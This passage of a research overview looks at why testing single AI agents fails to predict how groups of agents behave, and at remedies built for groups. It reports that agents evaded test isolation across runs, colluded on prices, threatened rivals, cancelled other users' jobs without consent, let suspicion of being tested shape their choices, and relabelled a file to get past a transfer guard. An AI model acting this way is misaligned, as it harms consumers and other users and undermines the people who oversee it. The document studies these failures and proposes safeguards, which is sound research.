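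Anthropic tested each model on 400 decisions of this kind, such as hiring, investment and buying property. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. The other models' groups did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, because the facts known to every agent supported the worse option.

Anthropic also gave all the facts to a single agent, which chose correctly nearly every time. The models would therefore have scored almost equally on a test of one well-informed agent, which would have missed most of the difference between their groups. According to Anthropic, human groups make the same mistake because people tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

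Training agents to trust their colleagues more would be only a partial remedy. An agent that believed every colleague would do well when the facts were divided among the agents, but badly when one of them lied. In a separate experiment, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which road to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent could catch it only by noticing that its reports contradicted the others. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

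### The search for software flaws

One result from Anthropic's experiments seems to show that a group can do far more than its members. Anthropic asked 45 copies of Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The copies shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. The group found 266 flaws, while agents that worked independently, each on its own section of the code, found 21.

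But the group also used much more computing. It processed 27 million tokens and the independent agents 6.5 million, so the difference shrinks from about thirteenfold to threefold when measured per token:

266 / 27 ≈ 9.9 flaws per million tokens

21 / 6.5 ≈ 3.2 flaws per million tokens

The group could also search anywhere, while the independent agents had to stay in each project's core folders. Roughly half of the group's findings came from outside those folders. Excluding those findings, the group's rate falls to about five findings per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate. Coordination may still have helped the group decide where to look, but the experiment can't separate that benefit from the benefit of being allowed to search outside the core folders.

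Here, the results of agents working alone were a fair guide to how much the group would find in the same code. Anthropic notes that the agents did not depend on one another's work, so when one missed a flaw, it did not affect what another found. The findings were roughly additive, much like the payoffs in the case where corrigibility composes.

The individual results were worse at predicting which flaws the group would find, since only 12 flaws appeared on both lists. Anderson also expects coordination to help more in a real attack, where many agents can act before the defenders respond and one agent can tell the others what to look for.

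### Putting simulated peers in the test

A developer could try to fix single-model tests by surrounding the model with simulated colleagues. Anthropic's test with the lying scout did this, with only one real model among the agents. The same approach would expose the agents in the online shop. The tester would tell the model that a person has stopped one of its colleagues, then watch whether the model restarts it.

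Simulated peers can also reveal how easily a model gives in to a majority. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo report that apparent agreement among other agents, combined with how the prompt presented their messages, turned 44% to 98% of a model's correct answers into wrong ones. The models had this weakness before alignment training, which reduced it somewhat.

In the advertising game, scripted colleagues could even do the whole job. A tester would tell each agent that the other is acting, waiting or off, and record its response. Three tests per agent are enough to work out every equilibrium. But the number of combinations grows quickly. With ten agents that have three options each, an agent can face

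3^9 = 19,683

different combinations of its colleagues' choices, and this still assumes that everyone chooses only once.

In a longer test, the colleagues have to react to what the tested model does. In the coding conflict, each act of sabotage provoked the next, and a script could start such a conflict but not continue it realistically. Testers can also script only behavior they have thought of. Few people would have thought to script a colleague that used filenames to set up a message board, as OpenAI's agents did.

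Asking one model to simulate a team is not a good substitute either. Shen and colleagues gave their single agent the list of roles in the consultancy and told it to simulate the team's discussion before writing its proposal. It still behaved very differently from a real team of agents, presumably because one model playing every role sees the whole problem and cannot leave a teammate out of a message.

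Using live copies of the model solves the problem of reactions, but that makes it a group test. Copies also can't show how the model interacts with other companies' models. Ten models can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and each new release adds more. As Anderson points out, a test that brings out bad behaviour in one agent can't show how a larger group would develop or what it could do.

Models may also notice that the other agents in a test are fake. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.2, an AI judge found internal signs that the model took the situation for a test and let this affect a real choice. The figure was between 32% and 36% for three earlier models, according to cheema (2026). In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema criticises Anthropic for hardly estimating how this suspicion changes the model's behaviour.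 A model that suspects the other agents are scripts may treat them better or worse than it would treat real ones.

Agents in different test runs sometimes interact. According to Anderson, AISI reported that copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and used accounts that those agents had created, although AISI had meant the runs to be separate. If runs affect each other, a tester who counts 100 of them as 100 independent results will be too confident in the average.

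### How far better models make better groups

Newer models did better in most of Anthropic's experiments, which supports the argument that improving individual agents improves groups. In some cases, though, the agents did better by avoiding one another. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game over 12 hours and measured how many of their proposed changes were merged into the shared code. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes, but few were merged, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them.

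Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents shared files and also merged most of their work. All the groups produced bad games, whichever model they used and whether or not they had a chief executive.

In the sepsis experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, the team fell furthest behind the single agent when the model was Mythos Preview, the most capable one they tested. That gap can grow even if the team doesn't get worse, because a stronger model can improve faster alone than in a group.

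It is also unclear what made the newer models better. Anthropic writes that coordination does not arise naturally from greater intelligence or individual alignment. Mythos 5's success could come from general ability, better alignment or practice with other agents during training. Anderson says public information so far shows only one kind of group training, in which agents learn to carry out subtasks for a coordinating agent. If such training explains the gains, those gains are weaker evidence that work on single agents carries over to groups.

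### What developers' system cards test

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. In August 2026, Anderson found very little in these cards about groups of agents. He named only some basic tests of multi-agent ability in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, and Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses. The Opus 5 card, published in July, lists "multi-agent orchestration" among the model's capabilities. A good score there shows that agents can work together, but not that they will refuse when they should.

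Anthropic summarised its safety tests for agents in its September card for Mythos 5.1. The tests covered malicious use of coding and computer-use agents, influence campaigns that the model runs by itself, and resistance to instructions hidden in the material it reads. The summary mentions no test of how several agents behave together.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's November card, lists a topic it calls "The Anti-Swarm" among the alignment tests. If this topic concerns whether the model joins or resists a group of misbehaving agents, the kind of test that Anderson found missing may be starting to appear.

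Anthropic learned from Vending-Bench Arena, a test with several agents, that it needed to change how it trained a single model. After Anthropic introduced training to help Claude resist hostile agents, Claude began to lie, threaten rivals, form illegal cartels and refuse refunds in the test's simulated businesses, as Anderson reports. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to that training and to some further training on business tasks. When it left both out of Opus 4.8's training, the behaviour disappeared.

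## Harms for which no single system is at fault

The cartels in Anthropic's simulated vending businesses disappeared once Anthropic changed how it trained Claude. That worked because the training was at fault. But prices can also stay high when every seller's agent does what its owner asked, without lying to anyone or breaking a rule.

In Google DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues define structural risk so that no remedy confined to one system, such as a probe, an overseer or an access limit, could prevent it. These tools therefore can't prevent a structural harm one system at a time, but that follows from the definition and isn't evidence that they are weak. If a limit on one trading program would have prevented a crash, the crash was not structural. The important questions are whether real harms fit the definition and how many systems have to change to prevent those that do.

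Some of the plan's examples fit this category better than others. In one, everyone relies on the same AI assistant for moral decisions, which could lock in that assistant's values. This example fits less well because the assistant's developer might prevent the harm by changing a single system. A better example is that AI could upset the balance between attack and defence by making deniable attacks easier. If one country's systems refused to take part, other countries could still attack.

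"One system" can also mean either one model or one agent that runs on it. Retraining one model may change thousands of agents, so a tool built for one system can sometimes affect a whole market.

### A high price without an agreement

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them 10 per unit. There are 100 buyers, each willing to pay up to 20, and they buy from whichever seller is cheaper. If both charge 20, they share the buyers equally and each earns

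50 × (20 − 10) = 500

in every round. A seller that cuts its price to 19 gets all the buyers and earns 100 × 9 = 900. But if its rival then responds by selling at cost for good, it earns nothing afterwards.

Whether the cut pays depends on how much the seller cares about the future. Let δ be the value today of 1 earned in the next round. Keeping the price at 20 is then worth

500 + 500δ + 500δ² + … = 500 / (1 − δ)

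which is at least 900 when δ is 4/9 or more. A seller that changes its prices every day values tomorrow's profit almost as much as today's, so it easily passes this test. With more sellers, each gets a smaller share and has more to gain from a cut. Three sellers need a δ of at least 0.63, and eight need 0.86.

Each seller's agent serves that seller faithfully, and buyers pay twice what the product costs. Economists call this tacit collusion. Competition law generally forbids agreements to fix prices, but these sellers have not made one.

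Strictly speaking, this example does not meet the definition of structural risk, because changing one system would be enough to prevent the harm. If one agent always charged 11, no buyer would have to pay more than that. But that agent would earn its owner at most 100 a round instead of 500, and the owner would probably replace it. The change would also work only if that agent could serve every buyer. If it had stock for only ten, the other 90 would still pay 20, and the harm would be structural.

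### Language models that set prices

Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning programs can arrive at high prices by themselves, but only after long and costly training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that language models reach high prices quickly. Two agents running on GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits. The agents could not exchange messages, and their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, retaliation or price wars.

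The researchers ran the game 42 times with two versions of the instructions. In one, they repeated that the agent should protect its profits. In the other, they encouraged risky experiments and pointed out that lowering the price usually increases sales. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. With the first, total profits came close to what a monopolist owning both firms would have earned.

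To find out why, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more, so the worry about price wars was at least part of the cause. The agents also tended to follow a rival's price cuts and increases, though this effect faded over several rounds. This resembles a milder form of the punishment in the example above.

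The results held when the two firms used different pricing agents, and again with the much newer GPT-5.2. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes a related experiment in which agents that sold several products divided the market between them.

Anthropic ran a similar game in its August 2026 experiments, with three to eight agents. Each agent tried to maximise its own profit, and all paid the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". When they could not communicate directly, they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

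Anthropic counts the second result as collusion too, but matching prices alone don't prove it, because sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price in a competitive market. The better test is how far the price was above cost, and Anthropic gives no figure for this. The evidence from Fish and colleagues is stronger because they compared prices with the competitive and monopoly levels.

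The private channel makes collusion much easier for single-system tools to detect. A monitor that reads one agent's messages could find an offer to fix prices without any information about the other agents. Without the channel, the monitor would find at most a plan to avoid a price war, which a competent human manager might also write. Fish and colleagues cite a survey in which managers with higher cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while others preferred to undercut competitors. An alarm for such plans would therefore go off at many honest firms. A deception probe should not react, because the agents have deceived nobody.

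Giving both sellers the instructions that mentioned selling more at a lower price reduced prices, though they stayed above the competitive level. But a regulator who read the two sets of instructions would have had little reason to object to either, because the difference between them looked innocent.

### One agent per user or one agent for everyone

Collusion harms people outside the group. Agents that serve different users can also harm those users, as Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) found in *Worse Together*, using 77 scenarios where people's requests competed for something they shared. In each scenario, they compared a coordinator agent that serves everyone with a team of agents, one per user, that can message each other.

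In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget for running jobs on AI models. In another, four programmers each want a fix added to shared software before a deadline, but there isn't time to test all the fixes. The score for both tasks is the value of the finished work as a percentage of the best possible result. In a third set, urgent patients contact a fully booked clinic. An attempt succeeds if the urgent patient gets an appointment in time and the clinic rebooks the patient who had to give up theirs.

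| Task | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared research budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Urgent appointments | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

A fourth task involved group food orders and travel bookings in which one person had a special request, such as only a side dish. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the team did.

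The shared budget comes closest to a structural harm. In one scenario, four researchers had jobs that needed 288 million tokens, and the budget was 100 million. If their needs were equal, each would want 72 million. Suppose three agents kept to a fair share of 25 million and the fourth did not. Together they would still want

3 × 25 + 72 = 147 million

so one agent that refused to hold back would be enough to exhaust the budget. In the pricing example, one agent that refused to keep prices high was enough to protect the buyers. How many systems have to change therefore depends on the harm, even when all of them behave reasonably.

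*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives water in a reservoir and capacity on a power line as examples of the same problem. It concludes that the agents' shared governance framework has to enforce the limits, because no agent has a reason to save the resource for the others.

Agents that respected other users' jobs did not solve the problem either. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher scores than other runs of the same scenario. A developer testing agents individually would rightly prefer one that leaves other people's jobs alone, even though the group may get less done. Many agents also did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

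At the clinic, much of the fault did lie with individual agents. When Opus 5's agents started with all the facts about a patient and still missed the deadline, they had usually booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information from relatives and to book before ending the call. The team's success rate rose to 95.3% with Opus 5 and 91.8% with Sonnet 5, which shows that changing many agents in the same way can remove most of a group's failures. The teams also did better than the coordinators, but only the teams had the new instructions, so this doesn't show that a team is better.

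The food orders needed a different remedy. Someone had nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but the agent had received it before ordering only 47% to 67% of the time, depending on the model. Rules against ordering early or overriding other users helped a little. A check in the shared ordering system, which blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, worked better. When the researchers reran failed orders with Opus 5, 73.1% succeeded with the check and 45.5% without it. Such a check is as simple as any safeguard for a single agent, but whoever runs the shared system has to install it.

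A coordinator isn't always the right standard. Users with rival interests may not want to share one agent that sees every request. A coordinator also serves only its own users. One agent that set prices for both sellers would be a monopolist, and buyers would pay more the better it coordinated.

### Losing influence gradually

In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues described a slower danger, which they called gradual disempowerment, in which people would lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system trying to seize power. In the scenario, as Jedlička (2026) summarises it in *Why do we need social singularity?*, firms replace workers with AI, so people lose their wages and their say in economic decisions. AI systems produce more and more of what people read and watch. Governments run by AI work efficiently but no longer give citizens a real part in decisions. Each loss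 can make the others worse, since people who earn nothing and pay no tax have less power over a government.

Competition between firms fits the definition better than most examples. A firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose customers to cheaper rivals, and changing its own AI system will not affect what its rivals do.

Tom Davidson disagrees in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or leave a few people with most of the power. If machines do all the work, the income goes to the people who own them. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them. People would also still decide which films and books to pay for. He doubts that the heads of a few governments and companies would let themselves lose control, since truthful AI advisers could warn them and there would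 be few enough of them to reach an agreement.

In notes he calls very rough, Davidson guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by misalignment. If he is right, single-system tools could directly prevent many of the plausible cases, because they help to find and correct misalignment. They would do less against concentration of power, since a perfectly obedient system also obeys an owner who wants to keep power from everyone else.

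Defenders of the hypothesis can answer that it matters whom the AI systems are aligned with. A tax authority's system might faithfully serve the authority but not the minister nominally in charge of it. Formal authority can outlast real control. Britain, for example, still collects taxes in the king's name, though monarchs long ago lost the power to decide how to spend them. The comparison is imperfect, because English kings lost much of their power through war and revolution rather than gradually.

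Davidson also tried to write the most convincing version he could, and found it more plausible than he had expected. In it, about 20 companies develop advanced models and hundreds of others adapt them for customers. People prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant dangers. Those who insist on truthful AI build fewer companies and own a shrinking share of the economy. Even if a test for flattery worked perfectly on every product, people could still buy the ones that fail it.

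The boldest claim for a single-system remedy comes from a commenter in a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, who argues that corrigibility would solve this kind of problem. The commenter uses the word in a sense that not all researchers share. The claim seems too strong if corrigibility has its ordinary meaning, that an AI system accepts correction. A corrigible system changes course only if somebody tells it to, and a firm that fears losing customers may never give the order. If all firms gave it together, corrigible systems would at least obey, whereas systems that resisted correction might not.

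Jedlička objects that people would fight back. He notes that every change in the scenario reinforces the danger and none slows it down, as if society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects protests, new political movements and large differences between countries. The expectation of powerful AI could itself cause upheaval, much as a bank can fail because customers expect it to and withdraw their money. His argument rests on historical comparisons, which he does not treat as predictions. It makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but social conflict could also do great harm.

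Nobody has yet shown that this process is under way or that it would be irreversible. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies a related problem in how people actually use language models, including cases where a person's actions stop reflecting their own values. It argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with independent AI agents. If such teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, they could drive out people who work without AI. Data on conversations cannot confirm this last step, which is an argument about competition.

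Davidson sees the slow pace as a reason to wait, because people will understand the problem better once it begins and will have AI to help them solve it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns, however, that people may not notice small losses of control until they have given up their authority. It calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment and suggests that methods for forecasting trends might then detect it early. Until people agree on what to measure, developers cannot test for it as they would test for hacking skills.

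### Audits that make rules enforceable

If no change to a single system would prevent a harm, a rule that applies to all systems might. Tools built for one system can then help indirectly by revealing who breaks the rule.

The pricing example can show why this matters. Suppose two countries each gain 500 a year by keeping an agreement to limit military AI. A country that breaks it gains 900 a year until the other finds out, and nothing afterwards. If discovery takes k years, keeping the agreement is worthwhile when

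δ^k ≥ 4/9

If discovery takes one year, δ must be at least 0.44, as before. The minimum rises to 0.67 for two years and 0.92 for ten. A tool that lets inspectors check a system sooner therefore allows less patient governments to keep their promises. The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows how quickly an audit would have to discover a broken promise for a government with a given δ to keep its word.

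An audit of pricing agents is easier to imagine. An inspector could put a firm's agent into a simulated market and measure how far its price rises from the competitive level towards the monopoly level. In the example with two sellers, a price of 18 would be

(18 − 10) / (20 − 10) = 80%

of the way. The experiments by Fish and colleagues show that such a test can find high prices that nobody would predict from reading the instructions. They also show how easily it could miss them. Because a few words made a substantial difference, the inspector would need the firm's exact instructions and would have to repeat the test whenever they changed. The simulated rivals would have to resemble the real ones too.

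The authorities appear to want firms to understand their pricing software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a criminal enforcement official at the US Justice Department's antitrust division, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." A firm that has to explain its model's prices has a reason to pay for interpretability and testing. But Glad's speech did not create a rule, and these experiments, which used simulated firms, don't show that an audit has ever lowered a real price or that it would work better than checking ordinary sales records.

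Audits can also backfire if rivals see the results. According to Fish and colleagues, one law firm advises companies not to publish anything about their pricing algorithms, because regulators might treat publication as a way of communicating with competitors. Critch hoped that rivals who could see how each other's AI systems work would cooperate more. That would be welcome among countries that want to avoid an arms race, but among sellers it could mean higher prices, so an inspector should report only to the regulator.

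### Help with negotiation

Davidson expects AI to help leaders reach agreements as well as warn them of danger. He compares their position to a game the same players repeat many times, in which cooperation can be stable. The two sellers kept their price at 20 through the same kind of repeated cooperation.

In experiments, AI agents have reached agreements with one another, such as the truces between Mythos 5 agents and the minimum prices in Anthropic's pricing game. But the argument for indirect transfer requires that AI can help governments or companies settle a dispute between people, and these agreements don't show that it can.

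More communication doesn't always improve results, either. Paliskara and colleagues tested teams of Opus 5 agents with and without messaging. Teams that shared a research budget achieved 30% of the best possible result when they could send messages and 7% when they couldn't. At the clinic, where agents could read shared notes about patients even when they couldn't send messages, the success rate was 69.5% with messages and 81.0% without.

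Negotiation also has a limit that better AI cannot remove. In the pricing example, all 100 buyers buy at any price up to 20, so the buyers and sellers together always gain 1,000 a round. The sellers get all of it at a price of 20, and the buyers get all of it at 10. An agent for the buyers could join the talks and object to a high price, but it could not find a price that both sides preferred to the current one, so someone would still have to decide how to split the 1,000.

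## Methods made for groups of agents

Besides helping agents negotiate, the people who run a team or a market can put one agent in charge of safety, penalise agents that break a rule, add an agent trained to persuade the others, or control who may trade with whom. If the critics of single-system tools are right, these methods should succeed where checks on each agent fail. Researchers have tested several of them, mostly in small simulations.

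### Making one agent responsible for the whole

People are less likely to help a stranger in trouble when others are present, because each can leave it to someone else. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and Srinivasan and colleagues looked for it in the teams that wrote the sepsis program. Coders may leave faults in other parts of the program to their teammates. They may also never run the finished program on patient data, so nobody notices that it sends sick patients home.

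Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, so the researchers also tried a group chat and three ways of assigning responsibility. In the first, they told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program. In the second, they told coders to report concerns to the manager. In the third, they had the manager appoint one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. Separately, they had the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole program before dividing up the work.

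Neither making everyone responsible nor reporting to the manager closed the gap. The table shows how the other changes affected the share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points relative to an ordinary team.

| Model | Group chat | Safety lead | Safety document | Lead and document | Single agent instead of a team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +54 | +79 | +54 | +84 | +59 |
| Opus 4.7 | +16 | +23 | +16 | +29 | +36 |
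| Opus 4.6 | −3 | +38 | +7 | +36 | +35 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | +16 | +5 | +19 | +1 |
| Opus 4.1 | +6 | −1 | +11 | +11 | +5 |

Teams with a lead and a document caught more cases than a single agent on four of the five models. Part of this gain may come from telling agents to care about safety, so Srinivasan and colleagues also tested a single agent with instructions that stressed its responsibility. The best teams were near the top of the range compared with both kinds of single agent.

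To find out why the lead helped, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the agents' records. It noted whether any agent had tested the whole program, seen it fail patients and tried to fix it. Across 1,054 runs, single agents caught 24.1 percentage points more cases than ordinary teams. After a statistical adjustment for those three behaviours, the difference was 3.9 points, so they account for most of it:

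(24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1 ≈ 84%

Testing and fixing the program also account for 76% of the lead's benefit, but only 6% of the document's. The document seems to work by making agents more cautious in their own parts of the task. These percentages are less certain than the benefits, because the researchers assigned the team structures at random but could only observe whether agents tested and fixed the program.

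Diffusion of responsibility explains much less of the gap on the news task, where the same behaviours account for 16% of it, a result that may be due to chance. A lead alone raised the average safety score by only 1.5 points. A lead with a document brought teams within a few points of single agents on every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams stayed 8 points behind. In the consultancy, an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command was enough to raise the score of Opus 4.1's teams above that of a single agent.

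All these teams ran on Claude models, and their members shared one goal. Rival firms would be unlikely to let one agent change everyone's work.

### Rules with and without penalties

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated market where two firms sell the same two products. An agent at each firm decides how much of each product to make, and a product's price falls as the firms make more of it. The agents cannot exchange messages, but they can still collude if each firm specialises in one product and leaves the other to its rival.

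The experiment builds on an earlier one in which the price was 100 minus half the total output. Suppose each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and each has a different cheap product. If they compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheap product and 27 of the other, the price of both is about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each makes 60 units of its cheap product and nothing else, the price rises to 70 and each earns

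60 × (70 − 40) = 1,800

Collusion is therefore worth an extra 356 a round. A penalty removes the incentive if

p × S ≥ extra profit

where p is the chance that the evidence leads to a penalty and S is what the penalty costs the firm. If a monitor catches a quarter of the rounds in which firms collude, the penalty has to be at least 1,422, or nearly a whole round's profit under competition.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a market without rules to two alternatives. In one, the agents' instructions banned colluding, dividing the market and holding back output, and warned that someone might be watching. In the other, a program checked public figures on output and market shares for signs of coordination. Firms it flagged received a warning, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. They could regain good standing by diversifying. Each version ran 90 times,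 with six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Measure | No rule | Written ban | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The written ban made little difference, probably because the agents were also told to maximise long-run profit and faced no consequences for ignoring the ban. Pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents even colluded more with the ban than without it. The penalties did not work through threat alone, since the program issued 427 fines and firms received at least one warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 runs.

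A weakness of the experiment is that the collusion score measures specialisation and market concentration, which are also among the signs that trigger fines. The notices even advised the agents to diversify. In the example above, suppose each firm made 35 units of its cheap product and 25 of the other. The price would still be 70 and each firm would earn 1,550, but the score would be 0 because the firms would be less specialised than under competition. Total profits were 16% lower than in the market without rules, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute this partly to the fines, so the drop does not show that customers paid less.

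Written rules can work in other settings. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) gave a planning agent a confidential file that it was not allowed to send to another organisation without approval. The agent broke this restriction in 46 of 384 runs when nobody told it about the rule, in 27 when it had a brief rule, and in none when it had a detailed rule explaining that the restriction still applies after the file is converted.

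Abdullah X also tested software guards that could block a transfer. A guard that relied on the file's current label allowed 22 violations, because the agent could change the label first. A guard that checked the original owner's permission allowed none, although the agent attempted a forbidden transfer in 51 runs. In 44 of those runs, the agent then finished the task in a permitted way.

In this experiment, sending the file without approval was worth 10 points and asking first was worth 9, so obeying the rule meant giving up only one point. The rule also banned an act that is easy to recognise, whereas a firm's agent has to judge whether it is holding back output or producing a sensible amount. Since only one agent made decisions, the result is weak evidence of how rivals would respond to a detailed rule.

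*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a 2026 position paper by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, argues that researchers should test a model together with the institution around it, meaning its rules and enforcement, and that a safety score is incomplete without a description of that institution. More punishment can provoke retaliation, so the paper calls for penalties that agents can understand and that are legitimate, proportionate and reversible. The simulated market's warnings and its way for agents to regain good standing meet some of these conditions.

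Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge open questions and propose experiments that vary enforcement, the mix of agents and how to repair cooperation after it breaks down. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) also offers principles and a research programme, and says people must keep authority over a group's goals and the risks it may take.

### Training one agent to win over the rest

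Penalties require someone with power over every agent. When the agents have different owners, one well-trained agent might still persuade the others to behave better. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a game between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, each team's members argue in turn and then vote on whether to cooperate with the other team or defect.

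| | Other team cooperates | Other team defects |
|---|---|---|
| Own team cooperates | 3 points | −6 points |
| Own team defects | 6 points | −3 points |

A team scores more points in a given round by defecting, whatever the other team does, but both teams score more if both cooperate than if both defect. Three rounds are worth 3, 5 and 10 times as many points, which makes defecting more tempting.

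The researchers had the language model Kimi-K2 play 10,000 games and kept the examples in which it argued for cooperation on principle. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, to imitate these examples. Teams of five untrained Qwen agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Replacing one of the agents with a trained one raised this to 62.2%. *Alignment Propagation*, an earlier account of the study written by Zheng, Hsing and colleagues, gives the increase as 26% to 62%.

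The trained agent also has a vote, so persuasion explains only part of the increase. When the agent could announce its choice but not give reasons, teams cooperated in 38% of rounds, so about a third of the increase did not depend on its arguments. An agent trained on general reasoning problems, none about cooperation, raised the rate to 41%. When instructed to cooperate, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than the trained agent.

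The effect also varied with the story around the game. In one set of tests, a single trained agent raised cooperation from 38% to 80% when the teams were sharing computer chips, but only from 32% to 36% when they were in a trade dispute. In teams of ten, one trained agent led to near-total cooperation in both stories. Each of these figures comes from only five games.

Persuasion can also spread bad behaviour. Hsing and colleagues trained another agent to argue for defection and placed it among Llama agents, whose cooperation fell from 62% to 13%. An attacker could use the same technique in an open network.

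A trained agent has less influence when it can talk to only one other agent at a time. Hsing and colleagues used Sugarscape, a simulated world in which 100 agents trade sugar and spice to survive. Trades succeeded 91.5% of the time when every agent was trained and 21.6% of the time when none was. This comparison is not evidence that good behaviour spread from trained agents to untrained ones.

Populations that mix trained and untrained agents provide a better test. Trades between untrained agents succeeded 34.8% of the time when no agents were trained, 34.5% when a fifth were, 30.2% when two fifths were and 38.2% when half were. A clear benefit appeared only late in the simulation, when the success rate between untrained agents was 55.3% with half the population trained and 17.9% with none trained.

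Hsing and colleagues acknowledge that more cooperation is not always better. An agent that is good at talking rivals out of a price war could also help them form a cartel.

Training can also teach an agent to improve a group's reasoning without promoting a particular choice. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, 2025) studied agents that interrupt a discussion to make the group reconsider. Common training methods assume a single user and don't account for a group changing an agent's suggestion before acting on it. In simulated discussions, an agent trained to account for these changes helped groups reach correct results more often than agents trained with the common methods.

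### Identity, reputation and separate markets

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, sorts possible remedies by who can apply them. A company can change every agent it runs. Companies that share a marketplace can agree on rules and let the marketplace enforce them. On the open internet, nobody has authority over all the agents, so their owners have to rely on voluntary standards and public services, such as registries that confirm who owns an agent. Registries matter because a fine or a bad reputation has little effect on an agent that can return under a new name.

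For shared marketplaces, the Australian report suggests linking every agent to an owner whose identity others can check. Each company would also sign the records of what its agents did and add them to a log that nobody can secretly alter. Investigators could then trace a failed deal across companies. A signature stops a company from later disowning a record, but it does not prove that the record is true.

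Reputation systems let agents see how others have behaved, and they depend on lasting identities. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes the choice as one between keeping a good name and taking what others have entrusted to the agent. Suppose a trusted agent earns 100 a week, while a new one earns 20 a week for its first ten weeks. Starting again then costs the owner

10 × (100 − 20) = 800

plus the price of a new identity. If that price is close to zero, an agent holding 500 of other people's money has a reason to stay honest, but an agent holding 1,000 does not. The loss is much smaller if the owner has spare identities that already have good reputations. *Tempting the Agent* notes that software can create and run many identities automatically, so reputation may need the support of a link to a person or company that others can hold to account.

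Another idea is to limit how far trouble among agents can spread. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), from Google DeepMind, discusses "sandbox" economies, in which agents trade in digital markets that are partly separate from the human economy. For example, agents might buy computing time with credits that nobody can exchange for money, so a collapse in the price of computing time would not harm people's savings.

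A completely sealed market would be of little use to anyone outside it, so its designers have to choose how much can pass through. They also have to install safeguards beforehand, because agents can make thousands of decisions before a person reacts. The Australian report lists automatic trading halts and compulsory delays between an agent's decision and the trade. The separation can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents turned a software service into a message board.

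Most of these ideas remain proposals, and the Australian report calls the infrastructure for open environments "largely immature". Some identity systems are already in use. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets shops and banks see that an agent made a purchase on a cardholder's behalf, but its use does not show that identities prevent collusion or fraud between agents. The market experiment with fines did not test this either, because neither firm could escape a fine by starting again under a new name.

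### Old parts in a new design

Most of these methods combine something that already existed with a new arrangement for the group.

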